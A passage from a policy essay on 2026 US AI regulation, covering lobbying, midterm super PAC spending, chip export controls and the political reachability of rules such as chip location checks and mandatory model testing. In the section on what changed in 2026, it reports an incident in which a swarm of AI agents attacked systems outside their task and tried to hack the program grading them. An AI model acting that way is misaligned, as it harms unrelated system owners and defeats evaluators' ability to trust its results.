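| OpenAI | $2.99 million | $1.2 million |

Lobbying spending rose again over the summer of 2026, as Congress began to discuss blocking unsafe models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million from July to September, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight.

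Nvidia's own filings leave out some of the lobbying on its behalf. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) reported that Tim Teter, the company's general counsel, helped run a nearly $10.5 million effort to preserve the industry's ability to sell to China. He worked partly through the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose board he has long served on.

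These sums are small compared with what was at stake. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion over the H20, roughly 900 times what it spent on lobbying that year. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports the increase in Nvidia's lobbying budget alongside the decisions of July and December 2025 to allow more sales to China, and mentions Jensen Huang's meetings with President Trump. The order of events fits the idea that lobbying worked. But the administration also wanted to protect a trade deal and had its own theory about keeping China dependent on American chips, so the lobbying may have encouraged decisions it was already inclined to make. The lobbying did not prevent BIS from tightening the controls in November 2026.

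Wilson himself distinguished between adopting a new policy and amending an old one. As Gustavsson explains, Wilson thought that new policies usually needed a change in public opinion or a dramatic event, which organised groups could rarely bring about alone, while amendments depended more on who gained and lost. The chip controls fit this well. Officials imposed them in 2022 as part of a new view of China, and Nvidia had far more influence later, when the question became which chips to license.

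#### Campaign money

AI companies and their investors also spent heavily on the 2026 midterm elections, mostly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give money directly to candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a count of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 with about $100 million, wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its largest donors. Its rival, Public First, has significant support from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards.

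The largest fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026) gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million, or 42% of what the two networks spent on all the primaries. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future removed a particular opponent without getting a friendlier candidate in his place.

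The results in November were no better. Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and observers told him the committees had realised how unpopular AI had become. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

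Most of this spending came too late to explain why the safety rules stalled. Neither network existed when Newsom vetoed SB 1047 or when President Trump revoked the reporting duty. The threat of a $100 million fund may have influenced legislators from August 2025, but the federal proposal Leading the Future most wanted, preemption of state law, kept failing. Anthropic's money supported regulation, so the two networks spent much of their budgets opposing each other.

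#### Two problems with counting costs

Gustavsson asks what costs and benefits should be measured against, which is hard to settle for the chip controls. When BIS opened the way to H200 sales in January 2026, Nvidia gained compared with the near-ban of the month before, but it still bore a cost compared with a free market because it needed a licence and could sell only a limited number. The decision therefore falls under different types of politics depending on the starting point.

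*Assessing the Lay of the Land* objects that the distribution of costs is a result of politics. In the November 2026 rule, for example, BIS required licences for Singapore, Brazil and three other countries but excluded companies with an American headquarters, so officials decided who would bear the costs as they wrote the rule. Low costs for American companies may therefore reflect those companies' influence, or officials' wish to favour them, and not be an independent cause of the rule's success.

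Even so, the idea that safety rules stall when they would cost developers a lot fits the record fairly well. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53, which would cost developers much less, and New York's RAISE Act became law only in a weakened form. The June order against Anthropic is the main exception, because it cost the company far more than any of these laws and was immediately binding.

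### Countable chips and control of chokepoints

An official can work out whether a chip needs a licence by looking up its speed in the maker's brochure and multiplying. Deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release, by contrast, requires choosing tests, deciding how hard testers should try to get around its safeguards, estimating how much harm a criminal could do without the model, and judging how much extra risk is acceptable. Experts can disagree at every stage. In the dispute over Fable 5, the government called a weakness a cyber weapon, while Anthropic called the same weakness minor.

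The number of suppliers matters as well. *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains why. Global networks such as those for bank payments and internet traffic tend to grow around a few hubs, because each new user wants to join where the others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (what Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect) or cut an opponent off (the chokepoint effect). Their best-known example is SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. It disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under pressure from the United States and Europe.

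The chip controls use both effects. BIS cuts Chinese companies off from advanced chips and collects information, for example by requiring sellers to list the intended remote users of the H200s they send to China. The chip case differs from a simple chokepoint because the main hub, TSMC, is in Taiwan, so Washington has to reach it through the foreign direct product rule. In 2025, Beijing used a chokepoint of its own when it restricted rare earths.

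This account explains why a government would choose chips to use against a foreign rival. It explains the stall in safety rules less well, because frontier AI developers are also few, and American officials can reach the leading American ones far more easily than a factory in Taiwan. If having few targets were enough, Congress would have regulated developers years ago. The June order treated one developer as a chokepoint by cutting off foreign users, but Farrell and Newman's theory concerns pressure on outsiders and offers little reason for a government to restrain a domestic company for the safety of its own citizens.

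A rule can also bind without a countable danger. SB 53 uses training computation and revenue, rather than a measure of danger, to decide which developers it covers, then holds them to their own frameworks. The 2023 reporting duty also used a computing threshold, and the June order had no published measure. Conversely, the diffusion rule counted almost everything, down to a national allowance in TPP, and still failed. Counting makes a rule easier to write and enforce, as Sastry and colleagues argued about computing power in general, but it does not give a government a reason to want the rule.

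### An agency that already existed

BIS introduced the chip controls by adding new codes to a list that exporters already used. The agency, its licensing officers and the penalties set by Congress were already in place. When ECRA became law in 2018, a transition provision kept earlier export regulations, orders and licences in force until officials changed them. Each new control has since become a base for the next. BIS defended its data-centre rule of November 2026, for example, as a "logical extension" of the existing requirement for Chinese-headquartered buyers.

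The contrast with the bills in Congress is the best evidence for this explanation. Chip sellers had two weeks to comply with the main licence requirement in October 2022, while most duties in the SAFE AI Act would start about 18 months after enactment. A legislator who wants quick results therefore has good reason to prefer a tool that already works.

But having an existing agency does not keep a rule in place if the administration does not want it. The 2023 reporting duty was also assigned to BIS, and it still ended when President Trump revoked the order behind it. California managed without a licensing agency because its attorney general can enforce most of what SB 53 requires. A rule requiring approval before each release would depend much more on specialised staff.

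This explanation may itself depend partly on rivalry, though not on the contest over AI. BIS was ready in 2022 because Congress had built the export control system to deny goods to earlier rivals. No comparable threat led Congress to build an agency for the safety of AI models.

### The cases side by side

The table below rates nine cases on the explanations. "Domestic developers" means American companies that build AI models, not chip sellers such as Nvidia. The agency explanation has no column because every federal case that used delegated power also went through the Commerce Department, so its ratings would be the same as those for delegated power.

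| Case | Rivalry motive | Delegated power | Cost on domestic developers | Countable object | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 chip controls | Main | Yes | Very low | Yes | Binding, since amended |
| AI diffusion rule | Main | Yes | Moderate | Yes | Never enforced, rescinded |
| H20 and H200 decisions | Cited for both bans and sales | Yes | Very low | Yes | Licence duty kept, sales allowed |
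| November 2026 remote-access rule | Main | Yes | Low | Yes | Binding |
| 2023 reporting duty | Minor | Yes | Low | Yes | Binding, then revoked |
| SB 1047 | Minor | No | High | In part | Vetoed |
| SB 53 | None | No | Low | In part | Binding |
| September 2026 accord | Minor | No | Low | No | Voluntary |
| June 2026 directive | Contributing at most | Yes | High, for one company | No | Binding for 18 days |

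Rivalry seems neither necessary nor sufficient for a binding rule. SB 53 became binding without rivalry as its motive, and the diffusion rule failed although rivalry was its main motive. The other explanations do no better. SB 53 did not need delegated power, and the diffusion rule failed despite ample delegated power. The reporting duty failed even though it covered a countable object, while the June directive bound Anthropic without one. The September accord did not become binding despite its low costs for developers.

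Comparing cases that are alike in most respects is more informative. The October 2022 chip controls and the 2023 reporting duty have similar ratings except on rivalry, and only the chip controls survived a change of president. This is the table's best support for the rivalry explanation. The comparison is imperfect because the duty rested on an executive order that President Trump had a political reason to revoke, while the chip controls were already a regulation. But he also chose to keep the chip controls, plausibly because of concern about China.

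Two other pairs of measures favour the explanation based on costs. The diffusion rule and the remote-access rule both came from BIS, concerned China and imposed licence requirements on friendly countries. The diffusion rule also limited where American companies could build data centres, while the remote-access rule largely spared those companies. In California, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and a year later signed SB 53, which cost companies less. Cost was not the only difference within either pair, though, because a different administration wrote the remote-access rule, and AI models had become more capable by the time Newsom signed SB 53.

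### What nine cases can show

SB 53 is a clear counterexample to the claim that every binding AI rule needs rivalry, but it does not disprove the weaker claims that rivalry makes a binding rule more likely or that a federal rule needs it to last. Among the federal cases, only the chip controls of October 2022 and the licence requirement derived from them have stayed in force for more than two years. Because these rules had rivalry, delegated power, a countable object and low costs for developers, it is impossible to tell from their survival alone which of these factors mattered.

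Nine cases are also too few to separate four explanations. If each rating were yes or no, there would be 16 possible combinations, and these cases cover at most seven. Every case with rivalry as its main motive also used delegated power. The GAIN AI Act, which had the motive but needed a vote, suggests that rivalry alone may not be enough, but it was one bill with a powerful opponent.

The cases are not independent either. BIS wrote the first four under the same statute, and California's legislators wrote SB 53 knowing why Newsom had vetoed SB 1047. The cases are also all famous ones, and adding bills that died in committee and chip controls that officials considered but never issued might change the pattern. Some ratings depend on judgement, especially those of motives, which officials have reasons to disguise.

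The AI OVERWATCH Act could soon supply one of the missing combinations. Rivalry motivates it, and it would cost chip sellers more than developers, but it needs a vote in Congress. If Congress passes it as part of the defence bill, that will be evidence that rivalry can produce a binding limit on chips without BIS choosing to impose one. If negotiators remove it, as they removed the GAIN AI Act, the case for delegated power as an explanation will be stronger.

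## Which binding AI rules are politically reachable

Nine cases cannot show which cause made the chip controls binding, but they can help in choosing which AI rule to pursue next. The October 2022 controls had several advantages at once, and a proposed rule that shares most of them should be easier to bring into force than one that shares none. A binding rule should therefore be easiest to achieve when the executive branch already has the power to impose it, its costs fall mainly abroad or on a few firms, and officials can count what it covers. A link to China also helps, especially in Congress.

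Five proposed rules compare as follows, from the easiest to the hardest to reach:

| Proposed rule | Existing federal power | Who would pay most | What officials would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification for chips | Probably, under ECRA | Chip sellers and foreign buyers | Where each chip is |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | In part | Cloud companies | Who each customer is and who owns it |
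| Security standards for model weights | Only for exports and foreign access | A few developers | Who can reach the weights, and how hard they are to steal |
| Testing before release | No general power | Developers | Whether the model is too dangerous |
| Limits on training or pace | No clear power | Developers | What happens inside the company |

The ranking is about politics only. A rule can be easy to pass because it does little about the danger.

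### Location verification for chips

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, fits the pattern best. It would require exported AI chips to have some way to verify that they haven't been diverted to a country such as China. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options in the draft: inspections of the buyer's site, statements by the company, and signals that reveal the chip's location.

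The signal method works because nothing travels faster than light. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key built into its hardware and returns it, while the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. It can't be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres from Singapore.

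A slow connection can make a chip look farther away than it is, but a smuggler can't make it look nearer without the key. A late or missing reply is therefore a reason to investigate, but not proof of smuggling. The check also doesn't show who is using the chip, so a Chinese company could still rent one that stays in Malaysia.

The Commerce Secretary would choose the method, and some choices would be much weaker than others. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that it would accept "periodic" site audits, which give a dishonest buyer time to prepare. It also gives the Commerce Department a year to require a first method, up from 180 days in the original bill. The department would have two years to assess stronger methods and up to two more to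 require them, so if Congress passed the bill in December 2026, the stronger checks might not arrive until December 2030.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the checks "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Jensen Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had software to help locate its chips, which supports Foster's account.

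The bill is one of three on chip security that senators were considering for the annual defence bill. Tim Scott first signalled support for such a set of measures on 3 December, according to a Politico report relayed in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). If negotiators leave the chip bill out, BIS could probably still require location checks for export licences, as it already requires laboratory tests for H200s.

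### Identity checks on cloud customers

Banks have to find out who their customers are before opening an account. A similar duty on cloud companies would make it harder for someone to rent a large amount of computing power under a false name.

BIS has already imposed part of this duty through its remote-access rule. For example, a German data centre that wants to rent 1,000 H100s to an Irish start-up needs to know whether the start-up has a Chinese parent company, because the chips total 15.8 million TPP, above the limit of 12 million. But the rule covers only customers tied to embargoed countries, so it doesn't give the government a general picture of who is training large models.

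In January 2021, at the end of his first term, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write a broader rule requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. The department published a proposal three years later, which would also have required reports on foreign customers training large models that could help with cyberattacks. It had not issued a final rule when President Biden left office. Officials had legal authority the whole time, which makes a rule easier to reach but doesn't ensure that anyone will finish it.

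Identity checks rank below location checks because American cloud companies would bear more of the cost and might lose customers to foreign competitors that ask fewer questions. A customer's identity is also harder to verify than a chip's location, since people can set up shell companies or split their work among several providers. Congress seems open to the idea, given the large House majority for the Remote Access Security Act. If the checks covered American customers too, the rule would lose its connection to China and resemble the reporting duty that President Trump revoked in 2025.

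### Security standards for model weights

A security standard could require developers to limit which employees can access a model's weights, keep the weights on isolated machines, and hire outside experts to try to steal them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei called for strong standards of this kind.

Foreign intelligence services are among the most obvious thieves, so the proposal has a natural link to China. It would also affect only a few companies, which have their own reasons to spend money on security because they would lose a great deal in a theft.

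BIS would have trouble using ECRA to set security standards for model weights stored in the United States, because the statute covers exports and releases to foreigners. The AI diffusion rule set such standards only for weights that American companies stored abroad. BIS could also set conditions on foreign employees' access to weights stored in the United States. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they secure their unreleased weights, but it lets each company decide how much security is enough. A uniform federal standard would probably need a vote in Congress.

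Even a very strict standard for protecting model weights would not stop foreign competitors from using distillation, which trains one model on another's answers and doesn't require access to its weights. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic blamed unauthorised distillation for how quickly its Chinese rivals were closing the gap.

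### Mandatory testing before release

On 30 November 2026 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined what a federal law on frontier AI should contain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a response from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, quotes the main provisions. Each frontier developer would have to:

- assess the risks whenever it begins to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents
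- submit its models to testing by government agencies or organisations they license
- give outside evaluators roughly the same access as its own employees.

The government could also block a model's release, training or internal use if it posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Amodei wants such decisions to follow a defined administrative process, which Anthropic did not get in June.

TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* describes an earlier, confidential draft bill from Anthropic that Politico obtained. According to the article, the government could have blocked a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. These limits are harder to apply exactly than a TPP threshold because the harm wouldn't have happened yet. Officials would have to estimate what people might do with the model,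 and how much of that they could have done without it. Lifland supports the power to block models but sees no way to avoid contested judgements, given the current science of risk assessment.

#### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies were shaping the rules to suit themselves. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote his reasoning that a large developer can absorb the fixed cost of compliance, especially if it sells a single family of models, but that the same requirements would not work for the many small custom models businesses are building. If testing a model cost $5 million, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.01% of it, while a start-up with $10 million in revenue would spend half.

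This is a good objection to testing every model. But Amodei's proposals are for frontier companies, and a law could exempt small companies by setting thresholds for revenue and training computation, as SB 53 does. Still, safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially ones that people can download and modify. A threshold high enough to satisfy Sacks would leave those models untested.

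The charge is also about motive, since Anthropic could benefit if its competitors had to pay for precautions it already takes. But two of Amodei's positions are the opposite of what you would expect from a company seeking protection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that states should be free to go further in most areas and that complying with a federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits.

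Sacks would rather rely on those lawsuits. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports his view that product liability should discipline AI companies without an approval regime. Liability doesn't require a new agency or a prediction of how dangerous a model is. But courts act after the harm, and a company that caused a catastrophe might be unable to pay for it. Amodei wants both liability and regulation.

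#### Why testing is closer than the chip case implies

Mandatory testing has few of the chip controls' advantages. Domestic developers would pay for it, no statute gives the government a general power to require it, and experts disagree about how to measure the danger. Yet the administration already examines new models under its voluntary framework, and companies know that refusing could lead to a letter like the one Anthropic received.

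Senators from both parties have also negotiated over a testing law. Stan reports that Ted Cruz, the Republican who led the 2025 attempt to suspend state AI laws, joined the September talks with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Klobuchar said any agreement had to require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. The shutdown of Anthropic's models added another reason to write rules. Rasser (2026) later argued in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government needed options between those two extremes.

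### Limits on training and on the pace of development

Amodei's most ambitious proposal is a waiting period. For 60 to 90 days after finishing a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to improve future frontier models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei wants to prevent models from building their own successors without people intervening or understanding the process.

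Lifland estimates that a wait of this length, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are median results from a model with wide uncertainty, and Lifland would prefer a longer wait.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a different proposal the same day, calling for evolving limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) describes Amodei as more concerned with how fast AI advances, and the OpenAI founders as more concerned with how much smarter than people it should be allowed to get.

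A waiting period is easier to write into law than a limit on intelligence, because days are easy to count. But a regulator would still have to decide whether a model was "significantly" more capable and whether anyone had used it for research. Research use is hard to detect from outside a company where AI writes most of the code, so the proposal depends heavily on the embedded evaluators. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies devote to AI research, which would be closer to the chip rules because computing power is easier to measure than a model's contribution to an idea.

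A limit on the pace of AI development is the least reachable of the five because it would directly burden American developers, and opponents would immediately ask about China. Even Amodei considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment and postponed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, but no competitor has to do the same. Lifland estimates that the waiting period would delay the automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept it up, while the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

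### What changed in 2026

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four largest American AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another in September 2026. By the end of November, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, had said there was "no path forward without regulation". The chip case had given no reason to expect AI developers to ask for binding limits on themselves.

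In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that progress had accelerated sharply since the summer because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was one of that summer's security incidents, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. On 30 November, Anthropic also disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack recent encryption standards, though the attack would take an impractical amount of computing power.

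Neither the break-ins nor the encryption research required a foreign adversary. The models belonged to American companies and ran on chips those companies could lawfully buy, so even perfect export controls would not have prevented them. These events better fit Wilson's account of new policies, in which a crisis can overcome resistance from the few companies that would bear the costs.

Public opinion moved in the same direction. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that midterm voters signaled they were "unhappy about AI", and that Democrats seem to be taking this seriously. But unhappiness with AI isn't support for a particular rule. Stanton describes fears of mass unemployment, cyberattacks and human extinction, and a law that addresses one may do nothing about the others.

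The White House is now a larger obstacle than the developers. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that the warnings in the developers' September appeal were running into political intransigence in Washington. Sacks told an interviewer that safety was up to the developers and that the fears were becoming "a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) described a chilly reception outside Anthropic for Amodei's November proposals. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws.

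### Objections to reasoning from the chip case

The ranking needs only the modest claim that each advantage removes an obstacle. The chip controls can't support a general rule on their own, because they are one episode and had all their advantages together, but some other cases, such as the GAIN AI Act, support the modest claim separately. A crisis can still move a rule several places up the ranking. In May 2026, an order to take a frontier model away from its users would have ranked near the bottom, but the Commerce Department issued one in June.

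#### What a president can trade away

Members of Congress who want to put chip limits into statute worry instead that a president can trade away limits imposed by executive action. The reversals of 2025 support that concern. If BIS made location checks a condition of its licences, a later administration could drop them in return for rare earths, whereas it would need Congress's agreement to drop checks required by statute.

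Defenders of executive action can reply that the licence requirement for advanced chips has survived every bargain so far, even though its terms have changed. Agencies enforcing an executive rule can also build up staff and records that a later law can use. The objection also applies less to some rules than to others. A testing duty would probably be safer in trade talks than a chip control, because Beijing wants American chips but has little reason to ask Washington to stop testing American models. American companies could still lobby against the duty.

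#### Agreement with China

Rules designed to hold China back may make an AI safety agreement harder to reach, as Sastry and colleagues' warning about international tensions implies. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if America gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. A government that expects to stay far behind has little reason to accept a treaty that freezes everyone's position.

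Amodei thinks export controls are compatible with an agreement with China. He proposes seeking coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and argues that developers could slow down together without giving up the American lead. Mowshowitz agrees that the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and reports that Amodei wants Congress to protect it by passing three export-control bills: the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that slowing down would help China.

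The size of the American lead over China matters a great deal. The lead averaged seven months on Epoch AI's measure, while Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" for safety work. If American developers lost a year and Chinese ones kept their pace, the lead would disappear. Chinese developers might slow down too, because they learn partly from American models and have fewer chips, but nobody knows by how much.

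Lifland doubts that the lead is anywhere near long enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which would probably require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that Washington was serious, and resume only if negotiations failed.

Export controls have not ruled out all cooperation. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, though that is far less demanding than a shared limit on training. Some chip rules might help with a treaty. Rehman points out that the Chip Security Act would allow the Commerce Department to record the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Inspectors could later use these records to check whether countries were complying with the treaty.

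### The argument that binding rules are out of reach

Some people concerned about AI safety draw a more pessimistic conclusion from the stalled safety rules. They argue that binding rules on AI are out of reach, so people who want to reduce the risk should work on technical safety research instead. The argument has four premises:

1. Governments will not impose costly duties on powerful AI companies.
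2. Lawmaking is too slow for a technology that changes every few months.
3. The rules that do become binding will not address the main dangers.
4. The same effort would reduce risk more if it went into technical research.

The chip case weakens the first premise. The government cost Nvidia billions of dollars in lost sales and made Anthropic take two models offline within hours. But Nvidia was restricted as a chip seller, and the order against Anthropic lasted only 18 days. A lasting and costly duty on AI developers would be much stronger evidence against the premise.

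The second premise is true of Congress so far. In his June essay, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. But BIS went from a letter to a general rule in about six weeks in 2022 because Congress had given it the power four years earlier. Lawmakers could do the same for AI safety by passing a broad law and letting an agency fill in the details. They would still have to pass that law first, and the agency would need people who could test models.

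The chip case does not refute the third premise, and in some ways supports it. The chip controls determine who can get computing power, and the June order determined who could use two models. Neither required anyone to make a model safer. Location verification, the most reachable of the five proposals, would show officials where a chip is but not what is running on it. SB 53 does apply to developers' safety practices, but it lets them set their own standards.

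The chip case has no bearing on the fourth premise. That premise depends on how much one more researcher could achieve compared with one more person working on policy, and on whether companies would use the results of safety research if the law didn't require it. Amodei believes that good practices spread because job candidates and some customers prefer companies that adopt them. But he also writes, in a passage that VandeHei and Allen quote, that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".

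Research can also make rules easier to write, so the choice between the two is less sharp than the argument implies. Testing duties are hard to write partly because nobody can yet measure a model's danger as reliably as BIS can calculate a chip's TPP. Better measurements would give Congress or an agency something more definite to put in a rule, and they would help developers even if Congress never acted.
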